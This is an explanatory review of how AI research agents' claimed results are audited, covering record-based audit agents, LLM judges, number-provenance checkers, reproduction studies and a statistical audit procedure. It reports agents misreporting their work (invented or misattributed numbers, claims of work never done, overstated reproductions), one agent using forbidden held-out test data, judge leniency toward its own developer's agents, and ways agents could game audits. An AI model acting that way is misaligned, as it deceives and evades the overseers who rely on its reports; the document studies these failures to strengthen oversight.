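Newer auditors do much better when the record is easy to search. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code in a record that separate audit agents can search. To test these agents, the team took 50 claims the system had made about its work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this with five different sets of 25. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick out the false claims and cite evidence against them.

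The team scored it by F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of false claims the auditor caught, $FP$ the number of true claims it wrongly flagged, and $FN$ the number of false claims it missed. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. With the report alone, the auditor caught at most about 8 of the 25 false claims on average, which is reasonable given that it had nothing to check the claims against.

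The same auditing model did worse on the records of two other systems. In one, the planted error raised the reported share of stars with a certain kind of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In the other, the error was a missing warning that the same validation set had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed it because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. This planted error is the closest to the faults described in the reality checks, and it was harder to find than a changed number.

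Queen and colleagues designed both the record and its auditors, so a test by another group would be more convincing. They note that the trial measures how well auditors find errors in a record, not how well they judge whether the science is correct. Every planted claim contradicted something the system had saved.

A smaller trial tested whether the audit agent helps people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the saved record and the audit agent, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults. Because the second group had both the record and the agent, the trial can't separate their effects.

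One audit also found a fault that nobody had planted. The system was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, and an audit agent traced some of the system's stored predictions to a download of the held-out test data, which the instructions had forbidden. The agent identified the round when this happened, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and continued from there.

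### 135 papers and one integrity check

*Into the Unknown* is a larger test on errors that agents made on their own. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published work, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra then checked each submission's files against a list of integrity questions, such as whether the reported numbers trace to the logs. It judged every submission four times, and the majority answer counted. A submission failed the check if it failed any question.

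Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Lee and colleagues sorted the problems in the other 114, many of which had several:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
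| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Submissions had to pass every question, and they faced about 18 on average. If a judge wrongly failed a sound submission on 2% of questions, independently, about 30% of sound submissions would fail the check. But most of the failures weren't narrow. If submissions had needed to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 would have passed, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passing submissions.

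The scientists who set the problems also read some of the papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal. It also agreed with about 80% of the weaknesses they raised as reviewers. This agreement supports the judge's assessments of the papers' content, but it doesn't show that the integrity verdicts are right, because the scientists weren't tracing numbers through log files.

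### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the judgments and found that such failures are usually not fabrication, though people often call them that. The judge's reasons often concern small differences between the paper and the work. For example, a paper states 400 passes through the data when the logs show 320, or ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

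Two annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found that 211 were reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning the value was in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run. The remaining six were missing from the files, though an agent could have computed them without saving them. After correcting for how it had drawn the sample, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

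| What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | A run of the baseline |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | A different version of the model |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording a time of 1.57 seconds |

The second case is especially bad for a comparison because it credits the new method with the baseline's score. This mistake can make the new method appear better even if both methods ran correctly.

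The obvious automated check, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers because result files hold so many values that almost any number matches one. One agent's files contained 0.1000 in 24 places. When the team altered reported numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses no language model and works as follows:

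1. It takes a number from the paper, together with the words of the sentence or the labels of the table cell.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number, and ignores large dumps of raw data.
3. It scores how well the words match each entry's label and file name. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words describing the entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

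4. It repeats this for up to ten nearby false values. For 0.4583 these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every false value.

For example, if the sentence has ten words and the entry has four, the number can pass when they share three words, which gives a score of 0.29, but not when they share only one, which gives 0.09.

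The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. This is good precision, but the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source. Most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are fine, so treating "not certified" as "false" would usually be a mistake.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite trade-off. Given the same evidence as the annotators, it recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. It therefore makes sense to use both and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

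The judge rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified 14% of Opus's numbers and 63% of Sol's. Only two or three of the judge's questions per submission concerned numbers, so it may have looked at correct headline results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because they labelled too few of Opus's numbers to test it.

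### Two judges, two pass rates

Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each judge the same 52 submissions four times. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus did so for 69.2%. On individual integrity questions, however, Opus was more consistent (92.7% against 87.6%). A submission fails if it fails any one question, so a single changed answer can reverse the verdict, and Opus's changes fell more often on answers that decided the verdict.

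Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the verdicts of Astra, the official judge, and Opus on 30 submissions, using the same prompt and questions. Astra passed six and Opus passed 12, including seven that Astra had failed. Opus failed one that Astra had passed. If the two judges were equally strict, their eight disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. The individual questions provide stronger evidence that Opus was more lenient. It failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per submission, a difference that would rarely happen by chance.

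Each model also graded papers by its own company's agents. Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate of 21 in 135. Nobody has checked which judge was right when they disagreed, and taking the majority of one judge's repeated gradings can't correct for that judge being consistently too strict or lenient.

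### Agents' reports on their own reproductions

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can reproduce published results and tell when they have succeeded. They gave four agents 100 papers from a leading 2025 conference, with whatever code, data and trained models the original researchers had released. For each paper, the team fixed in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a compute budget. Each agent had one attempt per paper.

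An auditor running on Claude Sonnet 5 then graded every attempt. It treated the agent's report as unverified and traced each number to the run that produced it. If the record left doubt, the auditor recomputed the score from saved outputs. An agent that had copied its number from the paper got zero.

The auditor confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. Agents can therefore understate their successes as well as overstate them, so a reader can't correct their reports by reducing every count by the same proportion.

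The auditor makes mistakes too. Three people graded the attempts without seeing its scores, one person per attempt, and the auditor's F1 against their grades was 0.82. If the people confirmed about 73 attempts, as the auditor did, then both confirmed about 60 of the same attempts, and each confirmed about 13 that the other rejected.

In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Because the auditor never repeated an experiment, Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the difference came from the seed or the hardware. The published number may also have been the best of several runs, in which case a faithful reproduction would usually fall short of it.

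The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write their own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In *RECLAIM*, the only consequence is that the attempt fails, but in a new research paper the unchecked version could become the baseline. This happened when an agent rewrote D3M instead of using the public code.

Agents that can reproduce papers could also audit them by rerunning their experiments, but they aren't reliable enough yet. The best agent tested reproduced 41% of results when code, data and trained models were all available. When code was unavailable, the best agent reproduced 15%. At these rates, a failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, and stronger agents might do considerably better.

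### When every number is traceable and the comparison is unfair

Suppose an agent produced the invented results table from the start, with its one-point gain, after trying forty settings for the new method and one for the baseline. If the agent logged both scores under the right names and its paper reported these counts truthfully, a provenance checker could certify both numbers. A judge comparing the paper with the files would find no contradiction, but the baseline would still be weak.

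Auditors can only look for what someone has asked them to find, and the four faults in Luo and colleagues' trial don't include weak baselines. The 15 submissions with misreported baselines in *Into the Unknown* have a different problem, since a paper can accurately report a poorly tuned baseline. But the scientists could add conditions about fairness. One condition required the new model and the older one to train on exactly the same data. Writing such a condition takes knowledge of the field, and the judge can check it by reading.

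| Auditor | What it did | Repeated experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector by Luo and colleagues | Read papers, logs and code | No |
| Judge used by Lee and colleagues | Went through each submission's files | No |
| Checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Matched numbers with entries in result files | No |
| Audit agents by Queen and colleagues | Searched the saved record | Can repeat analyses on request, but the trial tested claims against the record |
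| Auditor used by Salunkhe and colleagues | Read records and recomputed scores from saved outputs | No |

Reading submissions takes much less time than producing them. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the judge took 63 hours to grade them. AGENT4SCI's search for misconduct also relied on reading, although a separate agent had scored each submitted model on the hidden test data.

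*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary action logs make it hard to check whether an agent used fair baselines, but a complete log does let an auditor count the settings the agent tried for each method and so detect an unequal tuning budget. The log can't show how much of the gain would remain with equal budgets if nobody ran that experiment. For example, AGENT4SCI's audit flagged no misconduct in the main runs, and it took a tuning-only control to show how much of the gains came from tuning.

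## An audit procedure for an agent's claimed improvement

If the logs aren't enough to judge a claim, an auditor has to run more experiments. The designs that the reality checks used on whole literatures also work for a single claim. The auditor can keep the claim's own data and metric, as the recommender studies did, and use the tuning search and repeated final runs from the metric learning study.

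| Step | What the auditor does | What software can do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and metric | Names the method, baseline, data, metric and smallest gain that matters | Lock the record before any new run | The gain depends on which baseline run or grader the agent chose |
| 2. List every run | Counts the runs and settings behind each method | Build the list from the system that launched the jobs | Runs missing from the report, or very unequal tuning |
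| 3. Reproduce the baseline's published score | Runs the released code with the published settings on several seeds | Nearly everything, if the code works | An unexplained gap larger than the noise |
| 4. Tune the baseline | Gives it as many trials and as much compute as the agent used | The whole search, once someone has set the ranges | The baseline catches up |
| 5. Add simple baselines and a tuning-only control | Runs older or simpler methods, and a search limited to hyperparameters | Most of the coding and all of the runs | A simple method or tuning alone matches the gain |
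| 6. Measure seed noise | Repeats both methods with frozen settings, scoring them on validation data | Everything | The gain is small next to the noise, or some runs collapse |
| 7. Rerun both methods | Uses fresh seeds and test data that no search has touched | Everything | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| 8. Report the difference | Gives the average difference with a 95% interval | Everything | The interval includes zero |

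### Settling the claim before running anything

The claim that an agent found a better recipe is different from the claim that it reliably finds better recipes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes this distinction in examining 90 studies that described their own AI systems as self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection, but only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the improvement process. A language model did most of the classification, and the figures were lower in a sample checked by humans, at 45% and 14%.

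The type of claim determines how many runs an audit needs. For agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, *The Resolution Hypothesis* gives the number of runs per method as

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gain, $\sigma$ is the noise when one finished product is scored again, and $\tau$ is the spread in quality between products from separate runs of the process. An auditor testing one finished product can leave out $\tau$, but testing the process requires rerunning the whole agent. Across nine papers in this area, the median reported lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 to 23 complete runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

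The record also has to name the exact baseline run. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a forecasting project in which one seed of a new method did better than a reference run on two of four error measures, but worse on all four than another run, which the project called its control. The automated audit couldn't verify the claim because it lacked the reference run's identity, which a human reviewer later found.

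A bad metric can invalidate every later check, because a gain that comes from exploiting the grader will reappear on every fresh seed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports fixing flaws in evaluations, such as accepting only one answer format. When the team rescored the same products, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) guards against a similar problem with kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, by comparing the speedup on the isolated test the agent optimized for with the speedup inside a real training run.

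The list of runs should come from a program that the agent can't edit, since an agent's own list may leave some out. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the program that launches the experiments records every proposal, including invalid and failed ones, in a separate file.

An easy first check is to repeat the agent's final run exactly. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgement, agents registered a claim before each small experiment, and the team later deleted the results and ran the same code on a new machine. The value was identical in 335 of 407 cases, and the registered claim had the same outcome in 403. A rerun can expose an invented number, but it can't expose an unfair choice by the agent, because it repeats that choice.

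### Giving the baseline a fair chance

If the reproduced baseline differs from the published score, the auditor has to find out why before going on. In AGENT4SCI, a changed test set alone moved one baseline by more than 12 points, far more than most claimed gains.

The auditor then tunes the baseline with the same budget the agent used. If the agent made 40 runs, the baseline also gets 40. If the runs differ in length, the auditor matches total compute instead. Only 37% of the studies that Chen and colleagues examined gave a competing method a matching budget.

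A standard tuning program is a good choice for this search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared such programs with language-model agents on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The standard programs consistently did better when the search was limited to a fixed set of hyperparameters. Letting the agents also edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model proposed some of a standard program's trials.

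If the agent started from the baseline, steps 4 and 5 overlap, because tuning the baseline is also a tuning-only control. One search by the agent itself, limited to hyperparameters, is still worthwhile because the agent may try good ranges that the tuning program was not given. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little beyond existing tuning tools.

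Simple baselines should include minimal versions of whatever the agent did. If its method trains for longer or combines several models, the baseline should get the same extra training or the same number of models. *The Resolution Hypothesis* applied this type of test to prompts. For each agent, it took the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that sentence to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

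### Measuring noise and making the final comparison

The auditor should measure noise for both methods, because the new one may be much less stable. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training agents by reinforcement learning, withdraws a claim from its earlier draft for this reason. The draft had reported 0 successes in 14 attempts after one training update, but over five seeds the same update gave success rates from 0.00 to 0.86.

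For the final comparison, both methods keep their settings and run on seeds that the auditor draws only now. With averages $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$, standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, and $n$ runs of each method, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) \pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}}$$

where $t$ is about 2.1 for ten runs each. The auditor has to fix $n$ beforehand, as the organisers of the nanoGPT speedrun did.

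This interval accounts for chance variation in training. If all the runs use the same test set, the auditor also has to resample the test examples to account for chance in which ones were chosen. The runs should differ in data split and data order as well as starting weights, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend.

### A claimed gain of 1.5 points

An agent reports a score of 77.5 for its new method, against a published baseline of 76.0. The log shows that 77.5 was the best of 40 runs. The auditor first runs the baseline with its published settings and again gets an average of 76.0. The auditor then tunes the baseline with a search of 40 trials. Over ten fresh seeds, the tuned baseline averages 76.6 and the agent's method averages 76.9, with seed noise of 0.4 points for both.

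The claimed gain then splits into three parts:

$$77.5-76.0 = \underbrace{(76.6-76.0)}_{\text{tuning: }0.6} + \underbrace{(77.5-76.9)}_{\text{selection: }0.6} + \underbrace{(76.9-76.6)}_{\text{remaining: }0.3}$$

A selection effect of 0.6 points is plausible, because if all 40 runs had repeated one recipe, the best would have beaten the average by about 0.86 points. The tuning effect depends on the reproduction in step 3. If the published settings had averaged 76.3 instead of 76.0, half of the 0.6 points attributed to tuning would have come from luck or a different setup in the original paper.

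The interval for the remaining gain is

$$0.3 \pm 2.1 \times 0.4\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 0.3 \pm 0.38$$

or −0.08 to 0.68. The audit has refuted the claim of 1.5 points, which lies far outside the interval. It hasn't settled whether the method brings any improvement, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary if it led readers to conclude that the method does nothing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3, the auditor needs

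$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 28$$

seeds per method. It would be better to run 28 new seeds of each than to add 18 to the first ten, because a decision to continue after a promising result favours the new method. If the difference stayed at 0.3, the new interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.51.

### A noise check for spacecraft controllers

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* builds steps 2 and 6 and part of step 7 into an agent's research loop. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained small neural networks to steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. It could change only listed hyperparameters, and its instructions omitted the target and the baseline score.

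In the first problem, the spacecraft had to reach a target, and the score was its average final distance from the target. In the second, it had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and the score combined final distance with time inside the zone. Lower scores are better in both.

| Problem | Reference settings, 10 seeds | Agent's best single run | Agent's chosen settings, 10 fresh seeds | Gain in units of the reference's σ |
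|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4.04 m (σ = 0.26) | 0.094 m | 0.101 m (σ = 0.007) | 15.0 |
| Docking | 8.45 (σ = 1.55) | 0.33 | 0.38 (σ = 0.07) | 5.2 |

Both results easily passed the framework's threshold of two noise units. The docking controller also met the requirement to stay out of the forbidden zone on every seed.

On the docking problem, the network with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 when rerun with fresh seeds, so the audit chose a wider one that averaged 0.38. The framework also undid the agent's changes one at a time to see which mattered. On docking, more demonstrations and more training were enough to beat the reference by about five noise units. On the other problem, four changes looked useless when undone individually, but undoing all four together raised the distance from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. Auditors who test changes one by one should therefore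 also test the version with all the seemingly useless changes removed.

These gains aren't due to lucky seeds, but the 15 noise units measure the distance from an untuned reference. A random search of 60 trials reached 0.635 metres, about 86% of the way from the reference to the agent's result. The agent's gain also came entirely from tuning, because the agent could change nothing else. The random search sampled shorter training runs than the agent ended up using, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent searches better. A reseeding check like this takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can't replace step 4.

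### How AlgoPerf equalises tuning

AlgoPerf, the competition between training algorithms, shows equal tuning working at a much larger scale. Entrants may change how the weights update and a few related functions, such as the choice of training batches, but not the model. In the track with outside tuning, scoring works as follows:

1. The entrants supply ranges for the hyperparameters, or a list of five settings, to use on every task.
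2. For each task, the organisers run five trials with settings from the ranges or the list, and keep the fastest trial that reaches the target score.
3. They repeat this whole search five times with different seeds.
4. The entry's result on the task is the median of the five best times.

Taking the best of five trials is fair because every entry gets five trials, and the search counts as part of the method and is run five times. Using the median of the five searches also prevents one lucky search from deciding the result. On one image task in the 2025 competition, three algorithms, including the winner and the organisers' baseline, reached the target in at least one search but fewer than three, so none of them got a score for that task.

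In the track without outside tuning, an entry uses one configuration or tunes itself during the timed run. The two winners in 2025 beat the baselines for their tracks by about 28% and 8%. Schedule-Free AdamW won the track without outside tuning. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, it trained about 10% faster than the other track's baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, even though that baseline had five parallel trials.

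The organisers had to do a lot of engineering to make the comparison fair. Entries could use either of two software frameworks, which differ in their default starting weights and in how they compute one common function. One speech model initially took twice as long in one framework because the other had a faster built-in routine. An auditor who compares an agent's optimized code with an old baseline implementation could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

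In the 2026 round, Kasimbeg and colleagues examined why two entries of the Muon optimizer scored differently. A different framework and a more efficient implementation together raised the score by 0.029. Changing only the hyperparameters raised it by another 0.109.

Equal tuning doesn't show why an entry did well, though. The second-place entry was supposed to test AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but no task ran for much more than 100,000, so the average hardly took effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned baseline. Another entry that did use the average came twelfth of 13.

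AlgoPerf's targets are scores on validation data, and the competition did not use separate test sets. If an agent has searched against a validation score, its audit needs the unseen data in step 7.

### Paying for the reruns

In the invented example, the auditor needs 70 runs, compared with the agent's 40: ten to reproduce the baseline, 40 to tune it and 20 for the final comparison. Using 28 seeds per method in the final comparison would raise the total to 106. Those runs would take about nine hours at five minutes each, or two years on the same equipment at a week each.

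Scoring the 2025 AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, or more than five years on one machine. An entry with outside tuning took 3,469 hours on average. The organisers had already cut the trials in each search from 20 to five, and they proposed repeating each search three times instead of five, which would save another 40%.

For large models, an auditor has to settle for less:

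- If the log gives the number of runs and someone has measured the noise, a table of expected maximums shows how much selection could have added. This takes no new training.
- Rerunning only the two final recipes on fresh seeds removes the selection effect but leaves the tuning effect.
- Tuning only the baseline's learning rate takes perhaps eight runs and would have exposed much of the false gain in the LoRA and AdamW comparisons.
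- The whole audit can run on a smaller model. The optimizer studies show the risk, since Muon's measured advantage at larger sizes depended on how each team adjusted its settings.

The auditor can also stop early if the tuned baseline reliably reaches the agent's claimed score. Some statistical tests remain valid whenever the tester stops, so the auditor can add runs without inflating the false-positive rate. *PACE* (2026) uses such a test to decide whether a self-improving agent should keep a change, and reports that this uses fewer resources than accepting every higher score. Its guarantee covers each decision separately, so errors can still add up over a long search.

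An organisation with a thousand claims could run full audits on a random 30. If 12 held up, it could estimate that 40% of all the claims were sound, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 58%. Because the sample is random, this estimate wouldn't depend on which claims looked suspicious, though it wouldn't show which of the unaudited claims to believe.

### Who chooses the baseline

Whoever chooses the baseline strongly influences the result. Agents tend to choose older methods, and an auditor from outside the field may not know that a better one exists. Where possible, the baseline should therefore be chosen before the agent starts, either by someone who knows the field or from a public leaderboard. AGENT4SCI did this by first reproducing the best published model.

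Adding many baselines creates a smaller bias in the other direction, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the strongest baseline on validation data and using only that one in the final comparison.

Even a good baseline needs to be tuned by someone who wants it to win. Rendle and colleagues got their result for matrix factorization from a few well-chosen settings, and a large search in the wrong range would have missed it. AlgoPerf deals with this by letting each method's supporters supply its search ranges. An audit could do something similar by giving a second agent the same compute as the first and asking it to make the baseline win. The second agent would have the same reasons to cheat, so the audit would need to check its result with the same hidden test data and final reruns.

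### Auditors that share the agent's errors

Rerunning an experiment doesn't help if the auditor measures the wrong thing in the same way as the agent. Chen and colleagues express the problem as an equation. Suppose the agent's grader has a bias $b$, such as a preference for long answers, and the auditor's grader shares a fraction $\lambda$ of it. On average,

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

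If an agent's changes raised its score by 4 points only by making answers longer, an auditor with half the original scorer's bias toward length will still overstate the gain by 2 points. Running more seeds will make that figure look more precise without correcting it.

Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. To measure the shared bias, an auditor needs a reference with unrelated errors, such as a test that runs the code or labels that people have checked.

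Shared code causes the same problem. If the auditor reuses the agent's scoring script, $\lambda$ is 1 for any error in the script. Rerunning the same software any number of times would not have revealed the bugs that lowered the supervised baseline in mixed-policy research. For important claims, the auditor should write new scoring code from scratch and check that both versions give the same scores for a few saved models.

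An audit can be tested on cases with known answers. The auditor could submit changes that can't help, such as a new value for a setting that the training code ignores, along with a few improvements that other groups have confirmed. If none of 60 useless changes passes, the true rate of false passes is probably below 5%. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems, 19% included a control of this kind on their own loop.

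### Agents that know the audit

Publishing the procedure shows agents and their developers what they have to pass. An agent can't prepare for seeds the auditor draws after submission, but if it supplies the baseline's search ranges, it can leave out the good settings. It can also keep submitting until a useless change passes by luck.

Repeated submissions also reveal the hidden test data bit by bit, since the agent can adapt to each result. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE that tells the agent only whether a change passed, never the score, and demands stronger evidence as submissions accumulate. If an agent submits one change at a time and $p$ changes have already passed, the error probability allowed for submission $t$ is

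$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of even one false pass over the whole sequence. The last factor in the denominator counts the possible orders of earlier passes and failures, which are all the agent can have learned from the test set. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the first submission gets an allowance of 1.25%. The tenth, after two passes, gets about one in a million.

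The drawback is lower sensitivity. Suppose the old and new models disagree on a tenth of 10,000 test questions. By Sun and colleagues' approximation, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about 1.0 point on the first submission and 1.7 on the tenth. In their experiments, a language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing selection rules were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final classifiers were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

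The 2025 AlgoPerf competition used a different defence. After entries closed, the organisers drew altered versions of the tasks at random, and an entry that failed an altered task lost its score on the original. The altered tasks changed the ranking very little, and the organisers later proposed dropping them because of the cost. They acknowledged, though, that the altered tasks may have discouraged entrants from fitting their algorithms too closely to the known tasks.

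The hardest case is when a developer uses audit results as a reward in training. The agent would then learn whatever passes, including faults that the audit doesn't check for. For example, if the audit equalised the number of trials but not the size of the network, training would favour larger networks. Prime Intellect's speedrun prevents this by fixing the model and data, so that agents can change only the optimizer and related settings, but most research questions are too open for such strict rules. A developer could instead train on some of the audit's checks and keep the others, with their own baselines and test data, out of training. If agents improved on the first group but not the second, they would be learning to pass the audit without doing better research.
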